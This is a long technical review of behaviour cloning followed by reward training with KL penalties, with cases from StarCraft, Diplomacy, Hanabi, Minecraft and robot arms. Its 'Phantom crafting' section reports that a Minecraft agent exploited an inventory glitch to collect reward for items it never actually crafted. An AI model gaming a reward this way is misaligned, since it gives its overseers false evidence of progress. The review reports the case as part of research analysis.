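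The final AlphaStar agent made fewer redundant clicks than people do, but reward training may not be the reason. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a StarCraft agent built with two different sets of controls. When the agent selected units and gave them an order in one step, as AlphaStar does, 80 to 85 percent of its actions were effective. When it had to select units first and then give the order, as people do, about 50 percent of the clone's actions were effective. To find out what reward training did, one would have to count redundant clicks by AlphaStar's clone and by the final agent, using the same controls. One could also delete useless clicks from the human recordings before cloning and see whether the trained agent plays differently.

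### TStarBot-X: the same method with a weaker clone

TStarBot-X, from the Chinese company Tencent, followed AlphaStar's method with far less computing power. It played only Zerg against Zerg on one map and learned by copying 309,571 human games. Han and colleagues found that copying actions at their recorded frequencies worked poorly, producing a clone that beat the game's elite opponent 68 percent of the time. The figure rose to 85 percent when they gave more weight to rare actions and less to waiting and to a common all-purpose click. The learner then copied rare behavior more often than it occurred, which is the opposite of conformist transmission.

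Han and colleagues then tried AlphaStar's reward training, including the penalty for departing from the clone. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, so the penalty evidently doesn't guarantee variety. They also found that AlphaStar itself had used only four types of fighting unit in its published Zerg-against-Zerg games.

Han and colleagues also concluded that constantly holding the main agent near a weak clone kept it from improving efficiently. Against players in the middle ranks, their clone lost about half its games. On day 42 of a 57-day run, they added a second penalty, applied only in the first four minutes of each game, that held the agent near its own version from about 12 hours earlier. The agent then improved much faster. In separate week-long runs, agents with this second penalty also did better than agents without it.

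The formula for a penalized policy suggests why a moving reference point can help. Suppose the clone makes an error 90 percent of the time, the correct action earns 0.1 more reward, and the penalty weight is 0.5. If the reference point is always the clone, the agent never chooses the correct action more than 12 percent of the time. If each period instead uses the policy from the end of the previous period as its reference point, the correct action becomes more likely each time and overtakes the error after 11 periods. The formula is only approximate for TStarBot-X, which measured the divergence in the opposite direction. A moving reference point also resembles human culture more than a fixed one does.

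However, the published training objective still includes the penalty that keeps the agent close to the human clone after the change. Han and colleagues report no run without that penalty, so it remains a conjecture that the penalty limited the agent. The finished agent won 35 of 36 games against four highly ranked players, though two of them normally played other races.

### Why self-play can fail with human partners

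StarCraft matches have one winner and one loser. In such games, an agent that plays ideally won't lose on average, however strangely its opponent plays. This guarantee doesn't hold in games where players need one another's help.

Diplomacy has seven players on a map of Europe with 34 supply centers, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Everyone writes orders for their units in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, and players seldom get far without such help. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they propose alliances through their moves, for example by supporting a neighbor who hasn't asked for it. If a game ends in a draw, the players split one point in proportion to the square of the number of supply centers each controls. With seven players, the average score is about 14.3 percent.

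*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without human data and became superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, a single DORA agent among six agents trained on human data did no better than average. A single agent trained on human data lost badly among six copies of DORA. Each kind of agent played well among others of its kind, as one would expect if the two groups had different conventions.

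Starting self-play from a human clone helps, but it doesn't keep the agent compatible with people. Suppose, as a made-up example, that attacking a neighbor gains 2 points if the neighbor lets it pass and loses 3 if the neighbor retaliates. If people retaliate 80 percent of the time, attacking them loses 2 points on average. But retaliating also hurts the player who does it, so suppose self-play reduces it to 20 percent. Attacking the agent's copies now gains 1 point on average, so reward training makes attacks more common. When the agent plays with people again, it attacks and they usually retaliate. The human starting point affected only the early games, and after that the reward depended on what the copies did.

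An expert who reviewed DORA's games noticed something similar, remarking that it didn't seem to allow for people's vindictiveness. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports this remark and also measures the drift. As training went on, agents without a penalty played less like people, even when training had started from a clone. In a varied group of agents, mostly based on human data, the agent trained from scratch scored 13 percent and the one started from a clone scored 15 percent. A version that kept drawing its candidate moves from the human clone during self-play, while its judgment of positions improved, scored 20 percent.

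### piKL: searching for good moves near human ones

Jacob and colleagues, whose chess and Go experiments combined clones with search, developed a method called piKL for games in which players move at the same time. Each player $i$ in the search tries to maximize

$$u_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i, \tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected score, $\pi_i$ is the policy the search is working out, $\tau_i$ is the human clone and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

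On each turn, the program draws up to 30 likely sets of orders for every player from the clone. A second network, trained on human games, estimates the score that would follow from any combination of them. The program then simulates the turn many times. After each simulation, it makes a player's orders more likely if they would have done well against what the others chose, while the penalty pulls the probabilities back toward the clone. Each player's policy approaches

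$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average estimated score of the orders $a$. This is the same formula as for a penalized policy after fine-tuning, except that the program applies it afresh on every turn and to all seven players.

Suppose the clone chooses a set of orders 10 percent of the time, and these orders would score 2 percentage points more than the usual ones. piKL chooses them 12 percent of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$, 45 percent with $\lambda = 0.01$, and almost 100 percent with $\lambda = 0.001$. With a large $\lambda$, piKL therefore drops only the human habits that lower the score most, and as $\lambda$ shrinks, it keeps only those that barely affect the score. If people hardly ever choose some orders, though, these may not be among the 30 candidates, and then piKL cannot choose them at any value of $\lambda$.

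Jacob and colleagues tested how well piKL predicted human orders in 226 games and how it scored against six copies of the clone. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it predicted people about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it predicted people less well than the clone but better than searches with no penalty, and it scored about 5 percent more than those searches. In a mixed group of agents, piKL scored 32.9 percent and the best search without a penalty scored 31.3 percent. That difference could be chance, since each score had a standard error of 0.7.

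A mild penalty may improve the score because it applies to the other players too. A search without a penalty predicts that everyone will play to maximize their own score, whereas piKL predicts that they will play somewhat as people do.

### The tournament against people

Bakhtin and colleagues built piKL into self-play training to produce an agent called Diplodocus. During search, Diplodocus models the other players as a mixture of types, with $\lambda$ ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1, but it uses 0.0001 for its own moves after the first turn. At that value, a score advantage of only about 0.02 percentage points is enough for the agent to favor a move over one that the clone is nine times as likely to play.

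The researchers tested two versions, Diplodocus-Low, trained with a weaker penalty, and Diplodocus-High, trained with a stronger one. In the tournament, 62 people, from beginners to experts, played 200 games, each with six people and one agent. The two Diplodocus versions, DORA and BRBot each played 50 games. BRBot had trained to do as well as possible against the clone. The players were anonymous and knew that an agent was present, but not which player it was. To discourage collusion, the organizers paid people by the hour rather than by results.

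| Player | Average score | Standard error | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person (13 games) | 25% | 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 | 32 |

The ranking includes only players with at least five games and adjusts for the strength of the opposition. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. A contractor mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is more convincing, at about 13 or 14 points with a standard error of about 5. But DORA had neither a human starting point nor a penalty, so the tournament doesn't separate their effects. The evidence that a human starting point isn't enough comes only from games among agents.

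### Can either study tell conventions from errors?

One way to tell a convention from an error is to have one player drop the habit while everyone else keeps it. That player will do worse if the habit is a convention, like a driver who switches to the other side of the road alone, and better if it is an error. Measuring how well an agent predicts human moves doesn't distinguish the two, because a correct prediction counts the same whether the move is a convention, an error or a good move that anyone would find.

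We can't draw this distinction from the AlphaStar study, because its comparisons add or remove the whole penalty, which affects thousands of habits at once, and measure only overall strength. StarCraft opponents also don't need to cooperate, so the penalty probably helped by keeping strategies available for practice rather than by preserving conventions.

In the Diplomacy experiments with DORA, one player used a different style from the other six. The agent trained on human data lost badly in that position, while DORA did about average. This suggests that the value of a style depends partly on what the other players do, which is what we would expect if human play included conventions. But the experiments compared entire styles of play, so they can't isolate the effect of conventions. According to one of the experts who reviewed the tournament, DORA also made easily avoidable blunders when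 working alone, so some of its poor results had nothing to do with conventions.

The design of Diplodocus suggests a way to separate useful conventions from mistakes. The agent predicts that other players will keep human habits but is almost free to break them itself, so each turn it in effect tests what would happen if it alone deviated. If people would respond badly to a broken convention, the agent's estimated score should fall, and it will keep the convention. Dropping a habit that is merely a mistake should raise the estimate. This works only for moves the agent considers, and it depends on how well the agent predicts people and judges positions.

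On the first turn, Diplodocus plays with $\lambda = 0.01$, because Bakhtin and colleagues wanted varied, humanlike openings. At that setting, if the clone prefers one opening to another by nine to one, the other must score about 2.2 percentage points higher before the agent plays it more often. Copied errors should therefore be more common in the opening than later. One of the three experts criticized Diplodocus-High's early moves as Italy and France, and another thought its tactics were sometimes below human standards. But neither study checked whether people make the same moves in the same positions, so the agent may not have copied these weak moves from people. Two of the experts rated Diplodocus-Low as very strong or exceptional and the third called it very weak, though each had seen different games.

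### Later work on playing with people

Some of the same researchers later studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. Partners need to agree on what a hint means. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that human recordings contain mistakes, and that an agent trained to play with a clone may learn odd moves that work with the clone but confuse people. BRBot's habit of offering support to everyone in Diplomacy may have arisen this way.

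Hu and colleagues used piKL to generate better Hanabi games than people had played, trained a new clone on them, and repeated the process. Unlike the second penalty in TStarBot-X, theirs was always for departing from the original human clone, to stop conventions from drifting. The original clone scored 19.7 out of 25 when playing with itself, and the improved ones scored between 21.8 and 22.7. An agent trained to work with the improved clones then did better than human experts when each was paired with unfamiliar people. Since Hanabi partners who misread each other's hints do badly, the agent must have kept many human conventions while making fewer mistakes. We can't tell from the scores which mistakes it stopped making, or whether they were people's mistakes or the clone's.

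*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) includes a Hanabi test without the penalty for departing from human play. An agent that started as a human clone and was then trained on reward scored only 6.9 with agents that imitate people, and even less, 4.0, with itself. The score with itself shows that the agent had abandoned human play without learning another way to play well, so in this case the penalty protected basic competence as well as conventions.

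More recently, Cornelisse and colleagues applied the approach from Diplomacy to driving. They used a small amount of human data to keep simulated cars near human behavior, ran self-play for 20 billion steps, and studied how much human data the cars need to become more compatible with people. Here too, a penalty for departing from human behavior could preserve a convention, such as caution that other drivers rely on, or an error, such as driving more slowly than safety requires. To tell the two apart, one could reward slightly faster driving while keeping the rest of the penalty, and count how often the cars collide with simulated human drivers.

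## Minecraft: what an agent kept from 70,000 hours of human video

Go servers and StarCraft record every command a player gives, so researchers can clone players directly. But most recordings of people using computers are ordinary videos, which show the screen but not which keys the person pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) found a way to clone people from such videos, using Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world made of blocks, dig up materials and craft them into tools. They then trained their clones on reward under several conditions, and described what went wrong as well as what worked.

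### Inferring actions from video

The researchers first paid people $20 an hour to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They trained a model on 1,962 hours of this play to work out which action the player had taken in each frame. This task is fairly easy because the model can use frames from both before and after the action. If a tree shifts to the right from one frame to the next, the player turned left. The model got 90.6 percent of key presses right on recordings it had not trained on. Cloning is harder because the clone must predict the player's next action from past frames alone.

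Baker and colleagues then collected about 270,000 hours of online video with searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and kept the 70,000 hours without logos, webcam images or other modes of the game. The model labeled each frame with its best guess at the action, and a clone with half a billion parameters learned to predict these labels. The clone could make errors by copying a human mistake, predicting people badly, or learning from a wrong label.

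The clone chopped down trees, hunted animals and swam, but it was much less productive than people. In an hour it made 0.19 crafting tables on average, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Most tools require a crafting table, which a proficient player can make in about 50 seconds. A clone one-seventh the size predicted the online videos less well but played better, and made some wooden tools. After further cloning on play recorded in the researchers' own copy of the game, the larger clone played better. The researchers suspect that it had learned visual quirks of online video. If so, a clone that predicts its recordings better will not always make fewer blunders of its own, because the recordings may look different from the world it acts in.

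### Idleness that grew before any reward

People neither pressed a key nor moved the mouse in 35 percent of frames. Some were waiting for something in the game to finish, some were pausing between actions, and some had perhaps left the computer. Early clones often did nothing in 95 percent of frames or more. An exact clone would have done nothing in 35 percent, so cloning amplified a human habit before reward training began.

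Baker and colleagues don't explain the jump, but a small prediction error could cause it. Suppose people begin a pause in 2.7 percent of the frames in which they are active and end it in 5 percent of the frames in which they are idle. At 20 frames per second, their pauses last a second on average, and they are idle 35 percent of the time. A clone that begins pauses just as often but ends them in only 0.14 percent of idle frames will be idle 95 percent of the time. It could easily make this mistake because the screen doesn't show the player returning with the glass of water. It does show the preceding stillness, which usually predicts more stillness. Driving agents cloned from people can hesitate in a similar way.

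The researchers dealt with this problem by deleting idle frames from the recordings. They compared deleting all idle frames, only those in runs of three or more, and only those in runs of 21 or more. Deletion generally increased crafting, and deleting runs of three or more worked slightly better than the other two options. The researchers had already trained their largest clones on recordings with no idle frames when they learned this.

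Some clones stayed idle even then, because of how they chose actions. In the project's original design, the clone decided on each key separately. If a player always presses exactly one of ten keys, each a tenth of the time, such a clone will press none of them with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent, although the recordings contain no such frame. A later design that chose among 8,461 combinations of actions was idle much less often. Deciding on each key separately may therefore also have contributed to the original 95 percent.

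*NitroGen* (2026) reports that an agent trained on all 71,000 hours of its video, from more than 1,000 games, also predicted inaction too often, so its developers filtered the data. *TaskFrame* (2026) reports that 54.7 percent of frames had no key press in about 100 hours of play by Minecraft contractors. This is compatible with the 35 percent figure, because the mouse may have been moving. Fighting made up 3.2 percent of the segments, and the developers showed it to their learner six times as often as it occurred.

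Deleting every pause would also delete the useful ones. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of tools for research on a simpler game resembling Minecraft, gives the example of an agent that stands still behind a stone to block a skeleton's arrows. Its developers deleted pauses shorter than 20 steps and all inaction during sleep, but kept longer pauses. This reduced inaction from about 50 percent of the recordings to 3 percent and raised the clone's score from 95.5 to 97.7. Baker and colleagues' best filter instead deleted long pauses and kept the shortest. Whether a pause is an error evidently depends on the game, not just on the pause's length.

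### Four kinds of reward training

In the reward stage, the agent had ten minutes in a new world to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes proficient players more than 20 minutes. It had to gather wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, dig up stone for a better pickaxe and a furnace, smelt iron for a third pickaxe, and find three diamonds. The agent earned some reward for each item in the sequence, from an eighth of a point for a log to 8 points for a diamond pickaxe.

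The researchers started reward training from random actions, from the broad clone of all 70,000 hours, or from a narrowed clone. They made the narrowed clone by training the broad one further on about 3,000 hours of video from the first five minutes of new games, which they found by searching for phrases such as "episode 1." The narrowed clone learned no new skills from this, but it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the broad clone.

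| Starting point | KL penalty | Reward reached | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | No | Almost none | Occasional sticks |
| Broad clone | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Narrowed clone | Yes | 25 | Diamond pickaxes |
| Narrowed clone | No | At most 4 | Crafting tables |

The agent with a random start failed at the first step, collecting a log, which requires holding down the attack button for 60 frames in a row while facing a tree. A policy that presses the button in half of all frames will do this about once in a billion billion attempts. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) also found that starting from Baker and colleagues' clone was more efficient and stable than starting from scratch, in a version of the game where one action crafts an item. However, they list an agent that learned to make a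 stone pickaxe in 6 million steps without demonstrations, where crafting also took one action and blocks broke more easily. The agent trained from human video took 2.4 billion steps with the ordinary mouse and keyboard. The rules differ too much for a fair comparison, but human data seems to have been indispensable mainly because of the controls.

With the penalty, the agent that started from the narrowed clone made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 percent of episodes, compared with 57 percent for people given the same goal. It found diamonds in almost 20 percent, compared with 15 percent for people, but made a diamond pickaxe in only 2.5 percent, compared with 12 percent for people. People therefore made the pickaxe in four in five of the episodes where they found diamonds, and the agent in only about one in eight. The agent may have found its diamonds too late, or had too little practice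 at the last step. It had plenty of practice overall, since its 1.4 million episodes amount to about 27 years of continuous play.

The best clone did not lead to the best agent after reward training. The researchers made another clone from 420 hours of video in which paid players built a simple house. It made 213 times as many crafting tables as the broad clone and also made stone tools. In preliminary runs, reward training from this clone progressed faster at first, but after 800,000 episodes the agent from the early-game clone was ahead and showed signs of smelting iron. People building a house from wood, sand and dirt have little reason to smelt iron, so the house-building clone probably learned less about that later step.

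Each condition had only one training run because the experiments were expensive. Baker and colleagues argue that deep learning results vary little from run to run, but this is not always true of reward training. When Soubki and colleagues trained models on arithmetic, identical settings sometimes produced opposite results. The gap between 25 points and 4 is probably too large to be luck. The gap between 25 and 13 could more easily be luck, since it may depend on whether the agent happened to learn a single step, smelting iron.

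The run without a penalty also differed in its learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the policy. At the usual rate, the agent without a penalty did not even learn to collect logs. The researchers tried five rates and reported the best, about a seventh of the usual one. This run also apparently lacked the usual bonus for varied behavior, which the penalty had replaced in the other run. The penalty may therefore have helped by preserving skills, by keeping early updates from ruining the policy, or by encouraging exploration.

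### A penalty that fades

With $\pi_0$ for the pretrained policy and $\pi$ for the policy in training, the penalty was

$$\rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0,\pi) = \rho \sum_a \pi_0(a)\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)},$$

which averages over the clone's actions and not, as in the earlier formula for a penalized policy, over the new policy's. If the clone takes an action 5 percent of the time, a policy that stops taking it altogether incurs an infinite penalty. A policy that gives half its probability to something the clone never did incurs only 0.69 units. The penalty therefore does more to prevent the loss of old behavior than to prevent new behavior, which suits an agent that still has much to discover.

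For a single choice with fixed rewards, the policy that balances reward against this penalty is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\rho\,\pi_0(a)}{m - r(a)},$$

where $m$ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the clone makes an error 90 percent of the time and the correct action earns 1 point more. With $\rho = 0.2$, the error falls to 18 percent, and with $\rho = 0.027$, to 2.4 percent. It never disappears completely while there is any penalty.

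Those two weights are roughly where Baker and colleagues' training began and ended. They started with $\rho = 0.2$ and multiplied it by 0.9995 after every iteration. After about 4,000 iterations it was

$$0.2 \times 0.9995^{4000} \approx 0.027.$$

Baker and colleagues found that a high penalty weight kept the agent from pursuing the reward properly, while a low one failed to protect the clone's skills, though they give no figures for either. A fading weight helps because a skill such as smelting needs protection only until the agent has learned the steps before it. After that, smelting earns reward, and the penalty mainly preserves habits that the reward doesn't favor. The researchers write that fading guarantees that the agent can eventually maximize reward, but the weight was still 14 percent of its original value when training stopped.

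In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) compared a fading penalty with a constant one on a simulated robot, using the same direction of KL. With an initial weight of 0.6 that faded to zero, the robot succeeded in 93 percent of familiar tasks, against 86 percent with a constant weight. In unfamiliar settings the figures were 77 and 75 percent. Weaker fading penalties did worse, and the weakest, at 0.1, did worse than no penalty. That last result may be noise, since there were only one or two training runs per condition. The demonstrations came from a motion-planning program, so the experiment didn't test what happens to human errors.

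The formula also gives a rough estimate of what would have happened if the researchers had left the idle frames in. Their algorithm discounts rewards by 0.1 percent per frame, so one idle frame before a 4-point reward reduces its value by 0.004 points. If we treat every frame as a separate choice, a clone that is idle 95 percent of the time would still be idle about 95 percent of the time after reward training with $\rho = 0.2$, and 94 percent with $\rho = 0.027$. This suggests that a habit can waste most of an episode and still survive, because each instance reduces the reward so little. One could test this by training an unfiltered clone on reward and counting its idle frames.

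### Phantom crafting

In 2022, Baker and colleagues thought the broad clone had stalled at smelting iron because it was too unlikely to try, even with the right materials. Jeff Clune, one of the original researchers, later contributed to an account that gives another reason. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behavior by AI systems, the agent had found a glitch. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory before the ingredients move into place, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. The researchers' reward function counted this phantom item as crafted, although the item is useless and the game doesn't count it.

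The agent that started from the broad clone learned to collect rewards this way. A phantom crafting table can't be used to make a pickaxe, so the trick cut the agent off from later rewards. The agent that started from the narrowed clone avoided this problem. The researchers hypothesize that the narrowed clone had a stronger habit of crafting properly, since people repeatedly make tables and simple tools in their first few minutes of play. An agent that already crafts properly reaches the later rewards, which are worth more than those the trick earns.

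The two accounts partly conflict. Dharna and colleagues write that the agent from the broad clone failed to learn even what it needed for a pickaxe, but the original results show it mining iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe. The accounts may describe different runs. The agent may also have made real tables and pickaxes but phantom furnaces, which would explain why it reached the furnace stage but never smelted anything. The game's count of crafted items excludes phantoms, so it could be used to check this.

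### Human errors, forgetting or a poor reward?

Phantom crafting came from a flaw in the reward. People have no use for a phantom table, and closer imitation of people seems to have prevented the mistake. Baker and colleagues describe another weakness in the reward. After making a wooden pickaxe, an agent can earn its next points fastest by digging straight down for stone and leaving its crafting table behind, but it then needs the table again to make the stone pickaxe. People generally take the table with them, so the human habit was better than the one the next reward encouraged. The trained agent did learn to return to tables it had placed.

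Without a penalty, the agent stalled, which looks like forgetting. It could still make the four kinds of item its clone could already make (logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables), but it never learned to make a fifth. Idleness comes closest to a human error, but cloning made it far worse than it was in people, and the researchers removed it by hand.

The experiments therefore contain no clear case of a human error that survived reward training, but some may have gone unnoticed. Baker and colleagues counted items, and an agent that gets its iron by a wasteful route it copied from people scores nearly the same as one that takes a direct route. They mention that the trained agent rarely placed torches or burned coal, though they had expected a sensible player to do both, and that it sometimes burned its old wooden pickaxes as fuel instead of coal. Torches provide light and keep enemies away,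 but may not be worth the trouble in a ten-minute game. Without a count of how often the clone placed torches, it isn't clear whether reward training removed a human habit or the clone never had it.

### Forgetting skills before they pay off

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied this kind of forgetting more systematically. They divided a task into near situations, which the agent meets from the start, and far ones, which it reaches only after mastering the near ones. Because the agent uses the same parameters in both, training that improves it in near situations can ruin its skill in far ones before it reaches them.

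Their main example is NetHack, a game set in a many-level dungeon. The clone had learned from a program called AutoAscend, not from people. It scored about 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Ordinary reward training made it worse, and it did not recover. Reward training with a KL penalty in the same direction as Baker and colleagues' raised its score above 10,000. In a simulated robot task with four stages, a clone already knew the last two, but without protection for what it knew, it did no better than a robot trained from scratch.

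The penalty's effect also depends on which situations it covers. In NetHack, solving a box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon earns no immediate reward but gives access to valuable equipment. A penalty that compared the agent with its clone only in situations from the agent's own games protected this skill poorly, because those games did not reach the puzzle early in training. Rehearsing situations from AutoAscend's games worked better. In the robot task, where the clone had not learned the first two stages, penalizing differences in the agent's own situations failed completely because it held the robot to the clone's useless behavior in those stages. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that protecting a poor pretrained policy can prevent improvement, and they leave open how to tell which behavior is worth keeping.

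Even with a penalty, Baker and colleagues' agent lost much of what its clone could do. *GROOT* (2023), which introduces another Minecraft agent, reports that the reward-trained agent could no longer do most tasks unrelated to diamonds. Sensible players begin a new game by finding wood, but reward training had made the agent look for trees first wherever the researchers put it. The clone did better than the reward-trained agent on tasks that involved exploring.

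Still, reward training may cause less forgetting than further training on examples. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two in language models and robots. At similar performance on a new task, reward training preserved earlier abilities much better. Models forgot more when their policy had moved further from the original, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. This supports the idea behind the penalty.

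A reference policy can itself lose human behavior. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and Precup, 2026) studied methods that keep training the clone during reward training, when the original recordings are no longer available. The clone then learns from the agent's own recent actions, which are much less varied, and quickly loses what it had learned from the recordings. Freezing the clone worked substantially better on seven groups of simulated tasks. But in StarCraft, a reference that changed during training helped TStarBot-X, though that agent also kept a fixed one.

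*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can forget even when its set of tasks never changes. As a language model improves, it produces different solutions and learns from different problems, and it can lose solutions it found earlier. To isolate this effect, the researchers collected successful solutions from reward training and used them as examples for fresh copies of the model. In all six comparisons, copies that saw the solutions in their original order forgot more than copies that saw them shuffled.

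Their remedy is to keep showing the model its own past successes. On competition mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter model ended 17.5 percentage points below the best it had achieved on each problem, averaged over all problems. With replay, the shortfall was 4.5 points, and accuracy rose from 34.4 to 41.3 percent. In a comparison on mathematics, a KL penalty toward the original model allowed smaller gains than replay and more forgetting. (This penalty ran in the usual direction for language models, so the result may not apply to Baker and colleagues' version.)

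Replay should also be more selective than a KL penalty about which human errors it preserves, because it repeats only attempts that earned reward. It would not have preserved the Minecraft agent's ability to smelt iron, because an agent can't replay a success it has never had. If a successful attempt includes a clumsy human habit, replay will reinforce that habit too.

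## Robots: slow, hesitant and incomplete human demonstrations

Robot arms often learn from *teleoperation*, in which a person moves the arm by remote control while software records the camera images and motor commands. According to *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), operators move slowly and cautiously because of delays in what they see and in how the arm responds, and a clone inherits their inefficiencies and occasional errors.

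The recordings can also contain pauses, missed grasps and second attempts. Some are worth copying, because a robot that sometimes drops things needs examples of picking them up again. But a clone may learn to hesitate and retry where a direct motion would have worked.

Operators may also use different methods. If half reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a clone that predicts the average motion will hit the cup. Many recent robot policies avoid this by learning the distribution of demonstrated motions and sampling a whole short motion from it.

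### The copycat problem

A clone can also turn a harmless pattern in human behavior into a serious fault. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, and the recording has ten frames a second. A policy that ignores the camera and repeats the previous action will predict the driver's action correctly in every frame except the one where the car sets off. When this policy drives the car and is stopped at a light, it keeps repeating the stop and never leaves.

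Researchers call this the *copycat problem*. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls the case of the stopped car the inertia problem and traces it to a subtle bias in the driving data. People usually keep doing what they were doing a tenth of a second ago, which does no harm because they also watch the light. The clone learns to continue its previous action but not to change it when the light changes.

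A policy that outputs probabilities might instead learn that a stopped car sets off in about one frame in 300. The car would wait 30 seconds on average, as the driver did, but it might leave while the light was still red. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would raise the average wait to about two and a half hours. At a temperature of 0, the car would never move, because waiting is the more likely action in every frame.

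The same fault affects moving cars. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who steps into view. The demonstrator brakes at once, but the copycat tends to brake late or not at all. A cloned car can therefore brake late even if its demonstrator always braked in time, in which case it did not inherit the error. As with the clone that watched the dashboard light, the loss can be low despite the problem, even on recordings the clone has not trained on.

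One remedy, proposed in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), is to give more weight during training to the rare moments when the demonstrator's action changes. Another, from *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), is to make the clone's next action less predictable from its earlier ones. In a simulated walking task, the second method raised the average reward from 592 to 1,296, and it also raised reward in the five other environments tested.

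Reward training should also help, because a car that stays at the light can't reach its destination. But if the clone almost never sets off, the algorithm has few successful trips to learn from. Correcting the copying first, as the Minecraft researchers did by deleting idle frames, may therefore take much less practice.

### Actions that the clone never learned

Recordings can also leave out useful actions that people take only occasionally. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this can make reward training fail, using a task with a single choice among three actions.

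To make their example concrete, suppose a drawer is jammed. Operators pull it straight 96 percent of the time, lift it 2 percent of the time and press down on it 2 percent of the time. Pulling straight never works. In one version of the task, lifting always works and pressing never does, and in the other version the reverse is true. If we record ten attempts, there is a 66 percent chance that all ten show pulling straight. If they do, a policy that clones them exactly will always pull straight too.

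When this clone practices, every attempt fails and looks the same in both versions of the task, so even a million attempts would not show whether to lift or press. Any learning method must guess, and in at least one version it will guess right no more than half the time. A clone trained by policy gradient would keep pulling. If the clone had lifted in one of every hundred attempts on average, 300 attempts would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one lift.

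The operators in this example succeed only 2 percent of the time, but reward training that started from their actual behavior would have found the solution. Training that starts from the clone misses it because the clone gives zero probability to anything absent from the ten recordings.

Wagenmaker and colleagues' remedy, *posterior behavioral cloning*, takes into account how little the recordings may show. It begins by treating every possible demonstrator as equally likely, and then averages over them according to how well each fits the recordings. In a task where one can list the situations, the resulting probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ is

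$$\frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A},$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the number of times the recordings show that action in that situation, $T(s)$ is the number of times they show the situation at all, and $A$ is the number of possible actions. After ten straight pulls, lifting and pressing each get a probability of 1/13, or 7.7 percent. After a thousand straight pulls, each would get only 0.1 percent.

The version with a proven guarantee mixes this policy with the ordinary clone. In the drawer example, the new policy makes up a third of the mixture. The mixture then lifts with a probability of 2.6 percent, which gives an even chance of seeing a lift within 27 attempts. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the mixture has the same guarantee on performance before reward training as the ordinary clone. They also prove that no method with this guarantee can cover the demonstrator's actions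 much better than the mixture does.

Making the clone occasionally act at random is simpler, but it causes errors where the clone already acts correctly. If a task has 100 steps and one wrong action ruins it, a 1 percent chance of a wrong action at each step reduces the success rate to 37 percent. The posterior method adds variety mainly where recordings are scarce. With a thousand consistent recordings of each step and two possible actions, the mixture would still succeed about 99.9 percent of the time.

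Real robots' motions are continuous, so they can't be counted in this way. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train several networks on different random selections of the recordings. Where the networks' predictions differ, the recordings provide little information about what the operator would do, so the researchers add more noise to the demonstrated motions before training the clone on them.

The method was tested in simulation and on a real robot arm. The real arm's training data included only ten human demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. The arm also had to pick up a banana, which the demonstrations didn't show. In the results below, the clone proposed several motions at each step, and a second network, trained on the outcomes of practice runs, picked one.

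| Task | Practice runs | Ordinary clone, before and after | Posterior clone, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 simulated kitchen tasks | 2,000 | 22% → 36% | 24% → 63% |
| Corn in pot, real robot | 100 | 3/20 → 5/20 | 7/20 → 13/20 |
| Pick up banana, real robot | 100 | 2/20 → 10/20 | 4/20 → 16/20 |

Adding equal noise everywhere raised success on the simulated tasks to only 48 percent. The posterior clone's advantage is also fairly convincing for the corn, but with 20 trials per condition, the difference for the banana could be chance. The method helped little on some simpler simulated tasks.

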